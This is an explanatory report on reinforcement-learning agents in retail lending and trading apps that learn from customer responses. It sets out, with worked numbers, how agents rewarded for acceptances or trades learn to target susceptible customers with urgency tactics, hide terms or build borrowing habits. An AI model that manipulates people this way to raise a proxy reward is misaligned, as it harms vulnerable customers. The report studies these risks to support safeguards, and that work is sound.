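# Reinforcement-learning agents that optimise on customer responses: feedback loops, manipulation and safeguards in retail finance

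## What these agents are and where retail finance uses them

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which software tries actions, receives a score for each result and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. In retail finance, which covers lending, savings, insurance, investment apps and debt collection for individuals, the actions include setting a customer's interest rate or credit limit, sending a reminder and replying in a chat window. The score depends on what the customer does next.

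The agent is the firm's software that chooses an action towards a customer and learns from the result. A customer response is any recorded reaction that feeds the learning, such as a click, an acceptance, a missed payment or a complaint. The reward is the number the agent learns to maximise, and the policy is its rule for choosing an action based on the data it has about a customer. The firm's agent is distinct from the consumer's agent, an AI assistant that compares or switches products for its owner.

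### The learning cycle

A lender's app might show an existing customer no offer, a £1,000 loan or a £3,000 loan. The agent first reads the customer's record (the "state" in reinforcement learning), which might include income, current balance, recent missed payments and the outcomes of earlier offers. It then picks one of the three actions according to its policy. The lender's systems record the response, such as the customer taking the £1,000 loan, and convert it into a reward, perhaps the lender's expected profit on the loan. Finally, the agent updates its policy slightly before it handles the next customer.

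Suppose the agent values the £1,000 offer at £12 for customers of this kind, and this time the reward is £40. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards £40, to 12 + 0.1 × (40 − 12) = £14.80. If that exceeds the estimates for the other two actions, the next similar customer sees the £1,000 offer. The customer's reason for accepting doesn't enter the calculation, so the reward is £40 whether they needed a new boiler or misread the repayment schedule.

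A conventional credit-scoring model learns a fixed link between inputs and outcomes from labelled past cases and uses it to make predictions. An agent takes actions, and these determine which responses the lender sees. If it stops offering £3,000 loans to customers under 25, the lender gets no evidence of how they would have repaid.

### Exploration

To avoid such blind spots, an agent sometimes explores, meaning it takes an action that does not look best in order to learn about it. The simplest scheme, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action with a small fixed probability and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. Thompson sampling, also common, randomly draws a plausible value for each action, given the agent's current uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest draw. Actions with little evidence therefore get more trials than actions with a long record of poor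 results.

Unlike in a video game, a bad trial in lending affects a real person, who may carry a randomly chosen interest rate for years. Alfonso-Sánchez, Solano and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Reinforcement Learning*, ruled out training a credit-limit agent on live customers because seemingly random limit changes would give them a very poor experience. Live learning would also be slow, since the effect of a limit change shows only after about three months. Khraishi and Okhrati (2022), in *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit*, similarly argue that an untrained loan-pricing agent would start by quoting inaccurate rates, which would hurt both the lender and borrowers.

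Banks do run randomised trials on customers, usually as bounded experiments. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues cite one by Aydin at a large Turkish retail bank, which randomly chose which pre-approved customers would receive a higher credit limit. In the first quarter, borrowing rose by about 0.11 lira for every extra lira of limit. Raising the limit therefore changed customers' behaviour in a way that is relevant to an agent optimising for profit.

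### Four designs

The **contextual bandit**, the design in the loan example, picks one action per customer contact and counts only the immediate reward. "Contextual" means that the choice depends on the customer's record, and "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022) models scoring an applicant and deciding whether to lend as a single bandit problem, and tests several agents in modelled lending environments. Researchers have also designed bandits that set loan prices. Khraishi and Okhrati point out that these learn through random and potentially costly price experiments.

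**Full RL** also counts how today's action changes later rewards. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total value of taking action a in state s, and after each step corrects it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the customer's new state. The maximum is the value of the best action a′ available in that state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0 the agent optimises only the immediate reward, as a bandit does.

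This difference can change which loan the agent offers. Suppose a £3,000 loan earns £30 immediately and leaves the customer in a state worth a further £10 to the lender, while a £1,000 loan earns £20 immediately but tends to bring the customer back to refinance, a state worth £60. A bandit offers the larger loan because it earns more immediately. With γ = 0.9, full RL values the larger loan at 30 + 0.9 × 10 = £39 and the smaller one at 20 + 0.9 × 60 = £74, so it offers the smaller. The agent learns to encourage repeat borrowing because this increases its total reward, even though nobody told it to.

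**Offline RL** learns from records of an earlier policy's decisions and their outcomes, and tries nothing new on customers while it learns. The agent must still estimate the value of actions that rarely or never appear in the records. Some of those estimates will be too high, the maximum in the formula selects them, and the error spreads to other estimates. Conservative Q-learning, the method that Khraishi and Okhrati use, adds a penalty that lowers the estimated values of actions unlike those in the records and raises the values of actions that do appear there. When they almost entirely removed the penalty, the agent's prices moved far from the lender's historical prices and it failed to learn a useful policy. Some teams instead use the records to build a simulator of customers, in which an agent can explore freely.

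Offline training delays the feedback loop between the agent and its data but does not remove it. After release, the records log the agent's own decisions, and the next round of training uses those records.

The fourth design is a **language model tuned on customer ratings or sales**. Each action is a whole reply in a conversation, and the customer response may be a thumbs-up, a satisfaction score or a purchase. Tuning makes replies similar to those that scored well more likely. Often the developer first trains a second model to predict the score, then uses that model's predictions as the reward. A committee cannot approve or reject every possible reply in advance, as it could for a loan-offer agent with three possible actions.

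### Documented uses, live and simulated

Khraishi and Okhrati report that Trench and colleagues (2003) built a model for Bank One, a US bank, to choose credit-line increases and interest-rate cuts for card customers at regular intervals. The designers barred it from raising anyone's interest rate. The bank used the model, and its designers estimated a gain of about 5% in annual profit, or $75 million a year. The model was more a forerunner of today's agents than an example of them, because the designers first estimated how customers move between states and then calculated the best policy from that fixed estimate.

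*Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) gives a fuller account, this time from tax collection. It describes a system that began recommending actions for each overdue taxpayer in December 2009. The system recommends whether to write, telephone, file a warrant (a legal claim on the debtor's assets), take money from a bank account, pass the case to another team, or wait. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues) presents the underlying method. The agent learned offline from about a million records covering a few hundred thousand taxpayers, with some 200 facts about each. It needed full RL because a warrant brings in little by itself but has to come before any seizure. Staff wrote about 300 legal and business rules that determined which actions the agent could consider in each case.

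Revenue rose by $83 million, or 8%, in the first year. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, and collections usually grew by 2 to 4% a year, so Miller and colleagues credit the system with $40 to $50 million. Perhaps more important, the department filed 9% fewer warrants and made 3% fewer seizures while collecting more, so a learned policy can be gentler than the routine it replaces. It is less clear whether a commercial collector would see the same result, because fairness to debtors was one of the tax department's stated aims and the department had written much of the law into the agent's limits.

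In private lending, Yang, Lu and colleagues apply deep RL (RL with neural networks) to the collection of small online loans in *When Less Is More?*. They recommend the learned strategies for borrowers with good socio-economic backgrounds who miss an instalment, with the choice of strategy depending on whether they miss it early or late in the loan. In other cases, they found the lender's original, intense strategy more effective. Supervisors should examine this finding closely because it amounts to harsher treatment of less well-off borrowers.

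Khraishi and Okhrati trained their own pricing agent only on past records from an online US lender. The records covered roughly 200,000 approved car-loan applications, each with the rate offered and whether the applicant accepted it. The reward was expected profit: the probability that the applicant accepts, multiplied by the difference between the interest margin if the loan is repaid and the loss if it defaults. On applications held back from training, they estimated that the agent's rates would earn 21% more profit than the lender's historical rates, while lowering the average rate from 6.8% to 5.9%. This estimate depends on a model of how applicants would have responded to rates they were never offered. Under other plausible models, the gain ranged from 5% to 24%.

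Without seeing whether applicants in the held-back set had accepted or refused the lender's price, the agent cut rates by an average of 28% for those who had refused and kept them at about 95% of the old level for those who had accepted. It had learned to predict who would refuse. Khraishi and Okhrati note that someone who has just lost a job may accept an uncompetitive rate for fear of getting no other offer. In their data, that person looks the same as a customer who does not mind the price.

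Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues worked with card records from Rappi, a Latin American app that combines deliveries with financial services. Their agent decided whether to raise each customer's credit limit by a fixed percentage or leave it unchanged. The reward was the extra profit expected over the next three months, minus the money the company must set aside for likely defaults. They built a simulator from the records of 12,258 customers, trained the agent on 11,101, and let it choose at random one time in ten. In the simulator, it beat seven simpler rules, including an approximation of the company's own practice. It raised the limit for 19% of customers, favouring people who paid nearly all of their balance and people on higher interest rates. The researchers suggest that a higher limit might lead the first group to spend more and start paying interest.

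The simulator's errors in predicting customers' balances added up to 54% of the balances themselves, so the ranking of policies justifies running a trial but little more. The agent also takes less of the future into account than the term "full RL" suggests. Each step in its sequence is a different customer, and only the company's total set aside for losses carries over from one step to the next. The car-loan study has a similar structure, with a new applicant at every step, so neither agent follows one person through years of borrowing.

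*AI Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit* (2025), on Advanzia Bank's cards, comes closer to that. Its agent adjusts limits repeatedly, again in a simulator, to maximise expected profit over 24 months. In insurance, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on synthetic data to set renewal prices while keeping a minimum share of customers. In online advertising, Theocharous and colleagues (2015) used past records to train a policy that accounts for each advert's effect on a customer's lifetime value. A bank might do the same for the offers in its app.

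### How far deployment has gone

In a 2026 global survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 81% of financial firms were adopting AI at some level and 40% had reached the more advanced stages. More than half of industry respondents were piloting or deploying agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal and use tools with some independence. These pilots and deployments were mostly limited in scope and overseen by humans. Customer support was the most common customer-facing use. Mills (2026) cites these findings in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK conduct regulator.

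None of these figures is a count of RL agents. An agentic system may carry out a dozen steps for a customer without learning from the outcome, while a bandit that learns from every click as it chooses between two banners would not normally be called agentic. The Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) comes somewhat closer. Of the AI applications at the 118 firms that responded, 2% fell under "automation with dynamic models", which could include systems that keep changing in use, and another 2% made decisions with full autonomy. The survey's summary of model types does not mention RL. *AI Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit* reports that the adoption of RL in banking "remains limited", which is consistent with the simulated studies above.

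Mills lists continual learning, in which a model keeps updating after release, among the architectures that may shape the sector by 2030, and warns that such systems are harder to test and audit. A firm can get much the same effect sooner, without calling it continual learning, by retraining a pricing or chat model every month on what customers did under the previous month's version. Whoever approves a system therefore needs to find out whether customers' reactions change how the software treats the next customer, and how quickly, rather than rely on the vendor's term for it.

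An agent that learns from customer responses can drift, meaning that its treatment of customers gradually changes in ways the firm never intended. Drift can take three forms. The agent may put the most pressure on the customers who give in most easily, because their acceptances earn full reward. It may increase its reward by changing customers' wants, beliefs or habits. It may also come to treat some groups worse than others, because its past decisions skew the data it learns from next.

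## Choosing the reward: when a customer's yes is a poor guide to the customer's interest

A firm's systems do not record at the moment of sale whether the customer benefits, so the designer has to reward the agent using a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the firm wants. A common choice is acceptance of the offer, and most rewards count a pressured yes the same as a willing one. Acceptance may track benefit well enough for a monthly sales report, but it is less reliable as a reward because the agent keeps searching for whatever action raises acceptance, even if the customer doesn't benefit.

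### Why people say yes to things that cost them

Some customers stay with a product only because leaving takes effort. A person with £8,000 in an account paying 1% is recorded as "retained" whether they have compared the market or have been meaning to switch for three years. Firms can add to that effort. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK competition and consumer law, calls excessive or unjustified friction "sludge". Its *Evidence review of Online Choice Architecture and consumer and competition harm* gives the example of a customer who has to ring a premium-rate number to cancel a subscription. Inertia can also cost customers money. The CMA's *Algorithms* (2021) describes how some home and motor insurers identified the customers most likely to renew and raised their prices every year.

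Urgency gets people to act before they have thought. The CMA reports that messages about limited availability, such as "2 rooms left" on a hotel site, can lead people to buy more and spend less time searching. A loan offer that expires at midnight leaves little time to compare rates, even if the deadline is genuine.

Other customers misunderstand what they are accepting. They may mistake a monthly fee for a single charge, or an introductory rate for a permanent one. Their acceptance looks the same in the records as an informed one, and they may not notice the error until the first full bill arrives.

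Even a customer who understands the terms may give too little weight to later costs. Citizens Advice, a UK consumer charity, describes how digital platforms exploit "present bias", the tendency to value benefits today above costs tomorrow. Credit is the obvious example in finance, because the customer gets the money at once and repays it over months or years. An agent rewarded for acceptance will have received its reward and updated its policy before the customer makes the first repayment.

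Complaints cannot be relied on to correct these errors, because many people who regret a purchase never complain, and in the agent's data they look the same as satisfied customers. They may blame themselves, not know that they have grounds to complain, or not connect this month's overdraft charge with an offer they accepted in March.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) makes a general version of this argument about online platforms. When a user's own preferences conflict, a platform that treats engagement as a measure of what the user wants will fail to provide what benefits them. In the paper's mathematical model, engagement is still a good proxy on some platforms, with some kinds of content. A firm therefore has to work out whether the proxy is good in its own case, and the answer can change with the actions it lets the agent take.

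### Three policies for 10,000 customers

Suppose a lender has 10,000 customers, of whom 500 give in easily to pressure. It can send a plain offer or an urgent one with a countdown clock. Ten per cent of all customers accept the plain offer. The urgent offer puts off a few of the other 9,500 customers, so only 9% of that group accept it, but 40% of the 500 do.

An acceptance is worth £100 to the customer, except that any of the 500 who accepts the urgent offer loses £300. That customer might have borrowed more than they could afford, or paid for something they would have turned down the next morning.

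| Policy | Acceptances | Value to the other 9,500 | Value to the 500 | Total customer value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain offer for all | 1,000 | £95,000 | £5,000 | £100,000 |
| Urgent offer for all | 1,055 | £85,500 | −£60,000 | £25,500 |
| Urgent offer for the 500 alone | 1,150 | £95,000 | −£60,000 | £35,000 |

If all customers get the urgent offer, 9% of the 9,500 ordinary customers (855) and 40% of the other 500 (200) accept, for a total of 1,055. If only the 500 get the urgent offer, 950 ordinary customers accept the plain one and the same 200 accept under pressure, for a total of 1,150.

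The targeted policy looks clearly best on a sales dashboard, with 15% more acceptances than the plain offer, but it leaves customers as a whole £65,000 worse off. Customers are still better off in total under targeting than under urgency for everyone, because the other 9,500 don't see the countdown clock. The 500 targeted customers lose £60,000 in total under either policy.

### How personalisation finds the third policy

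This result can occur without anyone at the lender intending it. Suppose the agent is a contextual bandit that earns one point per acceptance, and its data includes how many times each customer checked their balance in the past week. The 500 happen to be the customers who checked more than ten times.

While it explores, the agent tries both offers on both kinds of customer. For frequent checkers, its estimates settle near 0.10 for the plain offer and 0.40 for the urgent one. For everyone else, they settle near 0.10 and 0.09. The agent then chooses the offer with the higher estimate for each kind of customer, which is the third policy.

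The agent learns the harmful half of that policy first, because susceptibility to pressure produces a large difference in response, and agents detect large differences quickly. The gap between 10% and 40% is so wide that 100 frequent checkers, with 50 seeing each offer, would normally be enough to reveal it. To establish with similar confidence that other customers slightly prefer the plain offer, the agent would need well over 7,000 of them for each version.

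The data contain no field marked "vulnerable", the FCA's term for someone whose circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. Deleting such a field would not help, because the balance checks carry the same information. The CMA warns that firms may sort customers, "unwittingly or otherwise", into categories that correlate with vulnerability. Few compliance teams would think to list phone battery level as a sign of vulnerability, but the CMA recounts that in 2016 Uber's head of economic research said people were more likely to pay a raised "surge" price when their battery was nearly flat.

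Real signals are rarely as accurate as the balance checks, and an imperfect signal spreads the pressure to other customers. If a share p of a segment gives in easily, the urgent offer wins more acceptances there whenever 0.40p + 0.09(1 − p) is greater than 0.10, which happens once p passes about 3%. Suppose the signal flags 1,000 customers, of whom only 400 belong to the 500. The agent still sends all 1,000 the urgent offer, so 600 ordinary customers also get the countdown clock. Acceptances rise to 1,114, and total customer value falls to £47,400.

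Personalisation can also remove a protection that the 500 used to have. Suppose the countdown clock in the urgent offer irritated ordinary customers more, so that only 7% of them accepted. Sent to everyone, the urgent offer would then bring in 865 acceptances, against 1,000 for the plain offer. A lender testing one message for all its customers would drop the urgent offer, which would protect the 500 from it. A personalising agent can send the urgent offer to the 500 and the plain offer to everyone else, so it still gets 1,150 acceptances.

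The lender could not have found this problem in its past data, because every acceptance of the plain offer was worth £100 to the customer and the proxy would have looked perfect. It failed only when the agent could win acceptances in a different way. Before approving a reward, a firm therefore needs to check it against every action the agent can take, including those the firm has never used. The CMA warns that where an automated system also chooses which variants to test, the tests themselves may lack proper oversight and do inadvertent harm.

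### Evidence from trading apps

The example assumes that small changes in presentation can shift financial decisions and that some people respond much more than others. *Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024), a study for the FCA, tested both assumptions on 9,140 members of a UK online panel, about half of whom used trading apps. The title refers to design features, such as notifications and prize draws, that encourage investors to use an app.

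Each participant received 10,000 experimental pounds, worth 50p in real money, and spread them over six company shares and three funds in a mock trading app. They then had five minutes to keep trading or switch to a dull typing task that paid 1p for each string of characters copied correctly. Prices moved unpredictably, but every investment had the same average growth, and each trade after the initial allocation carried a 2% fee. The best plan was to invest everything at the start and then switch to typing. Further trading reduced participants' earnings on average, so the number of trades is a good example of a customer response that diverges from the customer's benefit.

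The researchers randomly assigned people to a plain app or to one of four versions with an added feature. The first sent a pop-up about price moves every 15 seconds, with messages such as "Is it time to buy or sell?" The second awarded points for purchases, and the points improved the chance of winning £10. The third flashed prices red and green, and the fourth showed a leaderboard of successful traders.

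Users of the plain app made 13.6 trades on average. Notifications added 1.5 trades (11%) and the prize draw 1.6 (12%). The flashing prices and the leaderboard had no statistically significant effect on the average number of trades. No feature made the average portfolio riskier at the end, although notifications and the prize draw raised the share of trades in the riskiest investments from 36% to roughly 39% and 38% respectively.

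People completed 8% to 25% fewer strings in the typing task under the four features, a loss that a real app would not record. Those in the prize-draw group gave up about 3p of typing income each, while the draw was worth an expected 0.1p per person. If an agent had been rewarded for activity in the app, that outcome would have counted as a success.

The average effects hid large differences by financial literacy. Gathergood and colleagues classed participants as having low financial literacy if they answered at most one of three standard questions correctly, which 13% did. Their regression coefficients imply that the leaderboard raised trading by about 28% in this group and by about 1% among everyone else, and that flashing prices raised it by about 16% in this group and lowered it slightly among everyone else. A firm that measured only the average effect of either feature would have concluded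 that it made little difference to the number of trades. An agent with a good enough signal of financial literacy would have identified the low-literacy group and shown them the leaderboard.

Women also responded more strongly than men to notifications and the prize draw. Their trading rose by 17% and 18%, compared with 4% to 6% for men. Among people aged 18 to 34, every feature except flashing prices led to a riskier final portfolio. Neither low financial resilience (little money left over each month or little to fall back on) nor gambling-like investing habits made a detectable difference to how much people traded in response to the features, although fewer than half the participants answered the questions about gambling-like habits.

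These subgroup results deserve less confidence than the main ones. The researchers examined six ways of dividing the sample and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so one or two differences could be due to chance. Only about 240 people with low literacy saw each version of the app. However, the literacy result remained when they controlled for age and sex.

Field studies involving much more money also find that notifications increase trading and risk-taking. Gathergood and colleagues cite a study by Moss (2022), which found that notifications about price moves of 5% raised trading on Robinhood, a US app, by 25% immediately afterwards. They also cite work by Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam (2022), which used a large broker's records and found that notifications led customers to trade with more leverage, which magnifies losses as well as gains. The effect was largest among younger,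 male and less experienced investors. In the FCA's experiment, by contrast, trading rose more among women. The groups most at risk seem to depend on the feature and the setting, so a fixed list of vulnerable groups would be a poor guide to which customers an agent can most easily influence. According to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Review of Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability* (2024), regulators have paid little attention to how online design affects vulnerable groups in particular.

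*Playing the market* (FCA, April 2025) uses customers' trading records from several real platforms. According to the FCA's summary, apps with more engagement features tend to attract younger, lower-income users who trade more frequently. *FCA reviews trading apps* (2025), an account of the same study by the law firm Lewis Silkin, adds that returns were significantly worse on the apps with many features. Keen traders may choose apps with more features, so these associations do not by themselves show that the features caused the worse returns. The experiment can show causation, but only over five minutes and with 50p at stake.

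There is also no good evidence that British trading apps are currently doing widespread harm in this way. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi firm review of trading apps* (2025) reports that the firms reviewed used few engagement features, and that the FCA found none operating in a way likely to be harmful. This is reassuring about what human designers have chosen so far, but less informative about an agent that can choose the wording, timing and recipient of every notification, and whose reward rises with each trade.

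### Evidence from a loan website

The FCA's other experiment tested whether accepting a loan is a sign of misunderstanding it. For *Digital design for financial products and services* (2025), Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues built the website of a fictitious high-cost lender. They ran the study in January 2022 with 6,045 people who had used such loans or expected to. Participants chose a loan amount, received a quote, decided whether to accept it and then answered questions about the product.

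In the control version, the home page gave the product information in convoluted language. Two other versions moved it one click away, behind a link or a navigation menu item. The extra click is an example of both sludge and deceptive design, the FCA's term for design that may lead people to act against their best interests. Further versions simplified the text, or repeated the simplified text just before the decision. A "drip" version did not show the convoluted information until the quote page.

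When the terms were one click away, only 15% of participants followed the link and 5% used the menu. In the control group, 26% answered the question on repayments correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among four answers. The menu version cut this by 13 percentage points and the link version by 11. Both groups did worse than chance, so many of these participants had probably formed a wrong idea of the repayments rather than no idea. Simplified text, shown twice, raised correct answers to 40%. In the control group, 48% understood the amount borrowed, and this share was 11 points lower with the menu and 6 points lower with the link.

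In the control group, 54% accepted the quote, and hiding the terms did not significantly change that rate. Rewarding acceptances would therefore have given an agent no incentive to choose a page that left 40% of borrowers understanding their repayments over one that left 13% understanding them.

Only the drip version changed acceptance, lowering it by 4.9 points. An agent maximising acceptances would have dropped this version, even though it also raised understanding of the amount borrowed by 8 points. Belton and colleagues treat the fall in acceptance as only indicative, because they did not correct for multiple comparisons and the behavioural effects showed no consistent pattern across versions.

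The loans were hypothetical, so participants had little reason to refuse a bad one, and real borrowers might react more strongly to clear terms. Even then, acceptance might still be a poor reward. An agent rewarded for acceptance would learn to present terms clearly only if clear terms won over more customers than they put off. If clear terms led more people to refuse, the agent would learn to hide them, and if clarity made no difference, as in the experiment, the reward would not favour either approach.

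### Comparing the candidate rewards

Acceptance is one of several possible rewards. The table compares six by how long the agent waits for the result, how much the result varies for reasons unrelated to the agent's action (noise), and how the number can rise without benefiting the customer (gaming). The delays are typical orders of magnitude and vary by product.

| Reward | Delay | Noise | Ease of gaming |
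|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Seconds | Low, with plentiful data | Very easy: alarming wording or a prominent button |
| Acceptance | Minutes to days | Low | Easy: urgency or hidden terms |
| Retention | Months to a year | Moderate | Easy: make leaving difficult |
| Satisfaction | Minutes to weeks | High, since few people answer | Easy: ask contented customers, or ask early |
| Repayment | A month to several years | Moderate, since illness and job loss intervene | Moderate: refinance, or collect at the expense of rent |
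| Later outcome, such as total debt cost after a year | Months to years | High | Harder, if the firm fixes the measure in advance and follows everyone |

The rewards that are hardest to game also tend to be slow or noisy, which is why engineers choose ones that are easier to game. In the trading experiment, Gathergood and colleagues had about 1,800 people in each group, enough to easily detect the rise in trades. They found no significant change in returns, although across the whole sample each extra trade went with a return about 0.1 percentage points lower. That difference is small compared with the variation in returns between people, which had a standard deviation of nearly 29 points. If each trade does lower returns by a tenth of a point, a study would need roughly half a million people per group to have a good chance of detecting the notifications' effect on returns.

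Rewarding clicks or acceptances also penalises any pause that might help the customer. In *Digital design in customers' online journeys* (2025), a review of a small number of consumer credit firms, the FCA points out that friction can be useful when it gives people time to decide. It also notes that firms may already hold data showing customers moving too quickly past key information. An agent rewarded for completed applications would score lower for showing a cooling-off screen, because some people leave when they see one.

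Satisfaction ratings seem closer to what the customer wants, but the firm decides whom to ask and when. The CMA describes companies that predict which users will leave a good rating and time the request accordingly. An agent that controls the timing of surveys can learn to do the same. Ratings can also come too early, since a borrower who gives five stars for a fast payout has not yet made a repayment. The FCA found that firms could rely too heavily on positive online reviews as a sign that customers were doing well.

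Repayment shows that the lender got its money, but it is weak evidence that the loan benefited the borrower. Lenders are tempted to use it as a reward because it appears to show that the loan was affordable. However, the borrower may have repaid by taking out another loan or falling behind on the rent, and neither appears in the lender's records. An agent can also improve repayment by no longer lending to anyone whose income varies. Missed repayments are still a useful warning sign.

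Many teams respond by combining measures, such as counting acceptances and subtracting a penalty for each complaint. The example of the 500 shows how heavy that penalty would have to be. Suppose one in ten of those harmed complains and each complaint deducts k points from the agent's reward. The urgent offer is then worth 0.40 × (1 − 0.1k) points per contact, against 0.10 for the plain offer. The agent keeps sending the urgent offer unless k exceeds 7.5. A penalty of one or two points would not change which offer the agent sends, even though it would look responsible in a design document.

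Delay creates a similar problem. If a lender retrains its agent every month and measures customers' debts after a year, it will have released a dozen versions before the first complete results arrive. The lender can still train on a fast response if it also follows a random sample of customers for the full year and compares outcomes between treatments. It has to compare them within small segments as well as on average. In the original example, average value per acceptance falls from £100 to about £30 under the targeted policy, but among the 500 it falls from £100 to minus £300.

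The loan experiment suggests also measuring customers' understanding, which few lists of rewards include. Understanding can be tested within minutes, and in that study it changed sharply while acceptance stayed the same. Before customers sign, a lender could ask a sample of them what their monthly repayment will be. If the answers were used as a reward, the agent might learn to game this measure too, by showing the correct figure on the previous screen. The test would still give early warning that the agent was winning acceptances from people who did not know what they were accepting.

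### The case for learning from responses

A firm still has reason to consider what customers do, because customers know things about their lives that no bank can observe, and their choices reflect some of that knowledge. The CMA counts relevance and saved time among the benefits of personalised recommendations. It adds that personalised prices can match people with products more precisely and can bring in customers who would not pay a uniform price.

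Learning from responses can also reduce unwanted contact. Suppose a bank writes to 10,000 customers about a savings account and 1,000 open one, so 9,000 receive a message they have no use for. If the agent learns that 900 of the 1,000 come from one half of the customer base and contacts only that half, unwanted messages fall from 9,000 to 4,100, but 100 fewer customers open an account.

This saving depends on how the bank writes the reward. If the reward includes no penalty for sending messages, even a 2% chance of acceptance makes a message worth sending, so the agent will keep messaging everyone. Suppose instead that the agent gains 40 points for each account opened and loses 1 point for each message sent. Messaging a customer then raises the expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 2.5%, so the agent stops messaging the less interested half, whose chance is 2%. The penalty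 has to reflect the nuisance to customers, since sending a notification costs the bank almost nothing.

Later outcomes can also be a poor guide to the customer's interest, because somebody has to decide what counts as a good result and may be wrong about the customer. A borrower who takes on expensive debt to repair the van she works from may look worse off after twelve months even if the loan was a sensible choice. If she understood the terms and had time to compare them, her acceptance could be better evidence of her interest than her later balance. A firm that relied only on its own idea of a good outcome might refuse her the loan.

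A customer's response is a better guide to their interest when they know the price, feel the main costs soon, can easily reverse the decision and face the same choice often enough to learn from it. A reminder that a card payment is due tomorrow meets most of these conditions, because the customer who pays avoids a late fee and sees the result within days. An unrequested increase in a credit limit meets few of them. The customer may never actively accept it, and the interest builds up over months.

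Whether acceptance is a good guide to a customer's interest depends as much on the actions available to the agent as on the product. If every message gives the same facts with the same prominence and sets no artificial deadline, differences in acceptance are more likely to reflect what people want. If the agent can also add a countdown clock, acceptance partly measures how susceptible people are to the clock. The problem grows when the agent can plan over many contacts or compose its own arguments in conversation. But the 500 customers lose their £60,000 even though the agent sends only one message and considers only the immediate reply.

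## Checking whether the agent gains by changing the customer

An agent that deals with the same customer over many months can earn more reward by changing that customer. For example, someone who has never used an overdraft may start to rely on one, or an occasional investor may get used to checking share prices every day. If such a change brings in more reward later than the agent gives up now, the agent has an influence incentive, and training tends to move its policy towards making the change.

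### How the horizon affects what the agent learns

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal picture of the problem. Alongside the state s (the customer's record), they add a variable θ for whatever in the customer's mind affects how they judge an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. One transition rule covers both:

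T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that, after action a, the customer's record becomes s′ and their state of mind becomes θ′. An agent that counts clicks or acceptances as they arrive is maximising

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

where H is the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent adds up reward. Each term depends on what the customer wants at that moment, so the agent can raise the later terms by changing θ. It needs no data field for θ, because the customer's responses reveal enough about it.

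Suppose a lender's app can give ordinary service, which earns £5 a month from a customer, or send a daily prompt that builds a habit of taking small loans. The prompt irritates people at first and earns £2 in the first month. Once the habit has formed, the prompt earns £8 in every later month.

| Horizon | Ordinary service | Habit-forming prompt | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | £5 | £2 | Service |
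| 2 months | £10 | £10 | Tie |
| 3 months | £15 | £18 | Prompt |
| 12 months | £60 | £90 | Prompt |

With a discount factor γ instead of a fixed horizon, the prompt gives the agent a higher return whenever γ is above 0.5. The earlier refinancing example used 0.9. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple case in which the customer can change only once. If the average reward after the change exceeds the best average available without it (here, £8 against £5), influencing the customer becomes the optimal policy once the horizon is long enough.

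A one-month horizon removes this incentive, but it also ignores delayed harm. Suppose the habit ends in a default in month 12 that costs the lender £100. Over twelve months the prompt then loses the lender £10, while ordinary service earns £60, so an agent with a twelve-month horizon avoids the prompt. An agent with a horizon of three to eleven months still sends it, so extending the horizon from one month to six would make this lender's agent worse, and extending it to twelve would make it better. No horizon accounts for harm missing from the lender's records, such as missed rent.

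Some influence also brings immediate gains. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later. An agent with a one-step horizon always chooses it, while a longer horizon can take the loss of trust into account. They note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A bank's version might be an alert headed "Your credit score has changed" that opens a loan advert. No single horizon deals with both the alert and the daily prompt, so a reviewer has to check separately, for each kind of influence, when the firm benefits and when the harm affects the reward.

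### Which definitions of manipulation a firm can test

An influence incentive is not always bad. A savings app that rewards its agent for regular deposits gives the agent an incentive to build customers' saving habits, and many customers install the app to form one. Whether influence counts as manipulation depends on the definition of manipulation, and researchers disagree about which one to use.

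In *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) consider software whose reward depends on what a person does, so that it gains by steering them. They classify this steering by method. Coercion restricts the person's options, as when a site makes users watch a promotional video before they can continue. Deception misrepresents what an option will lead to. Everything else is persuasion, which includes trading, where the software offers something that benefits both sides, and nudging, which works through the person's biases and may or may not help them. Offering a cheaper refinancing deal would be trading, and presetting a loan slider to the maximum would be nudging.

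Burr and colleagues treat lasting changes in the person separately and call them second-order effects. Repeated contact may alter what someone values, as in behavioural addiction, or what they believe. The habit-forming prompt belongs in this category, although each message might pass as an ordinary nudge. A compliance team that reviews messages one at a time could therefore approve all of them.

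Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify four elements that a definition of manipulation might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't settle on one combination, and each element raises its own measurement problems.

Incentive is the easiest to check before release. A firm can calculate, as in the table above, whether the agent's reward would rise if customers changed in a particular way. The result is only as accurate as the firm's estimate of how customers respond, and an agent may not act on an incentive if it has too little data or training.

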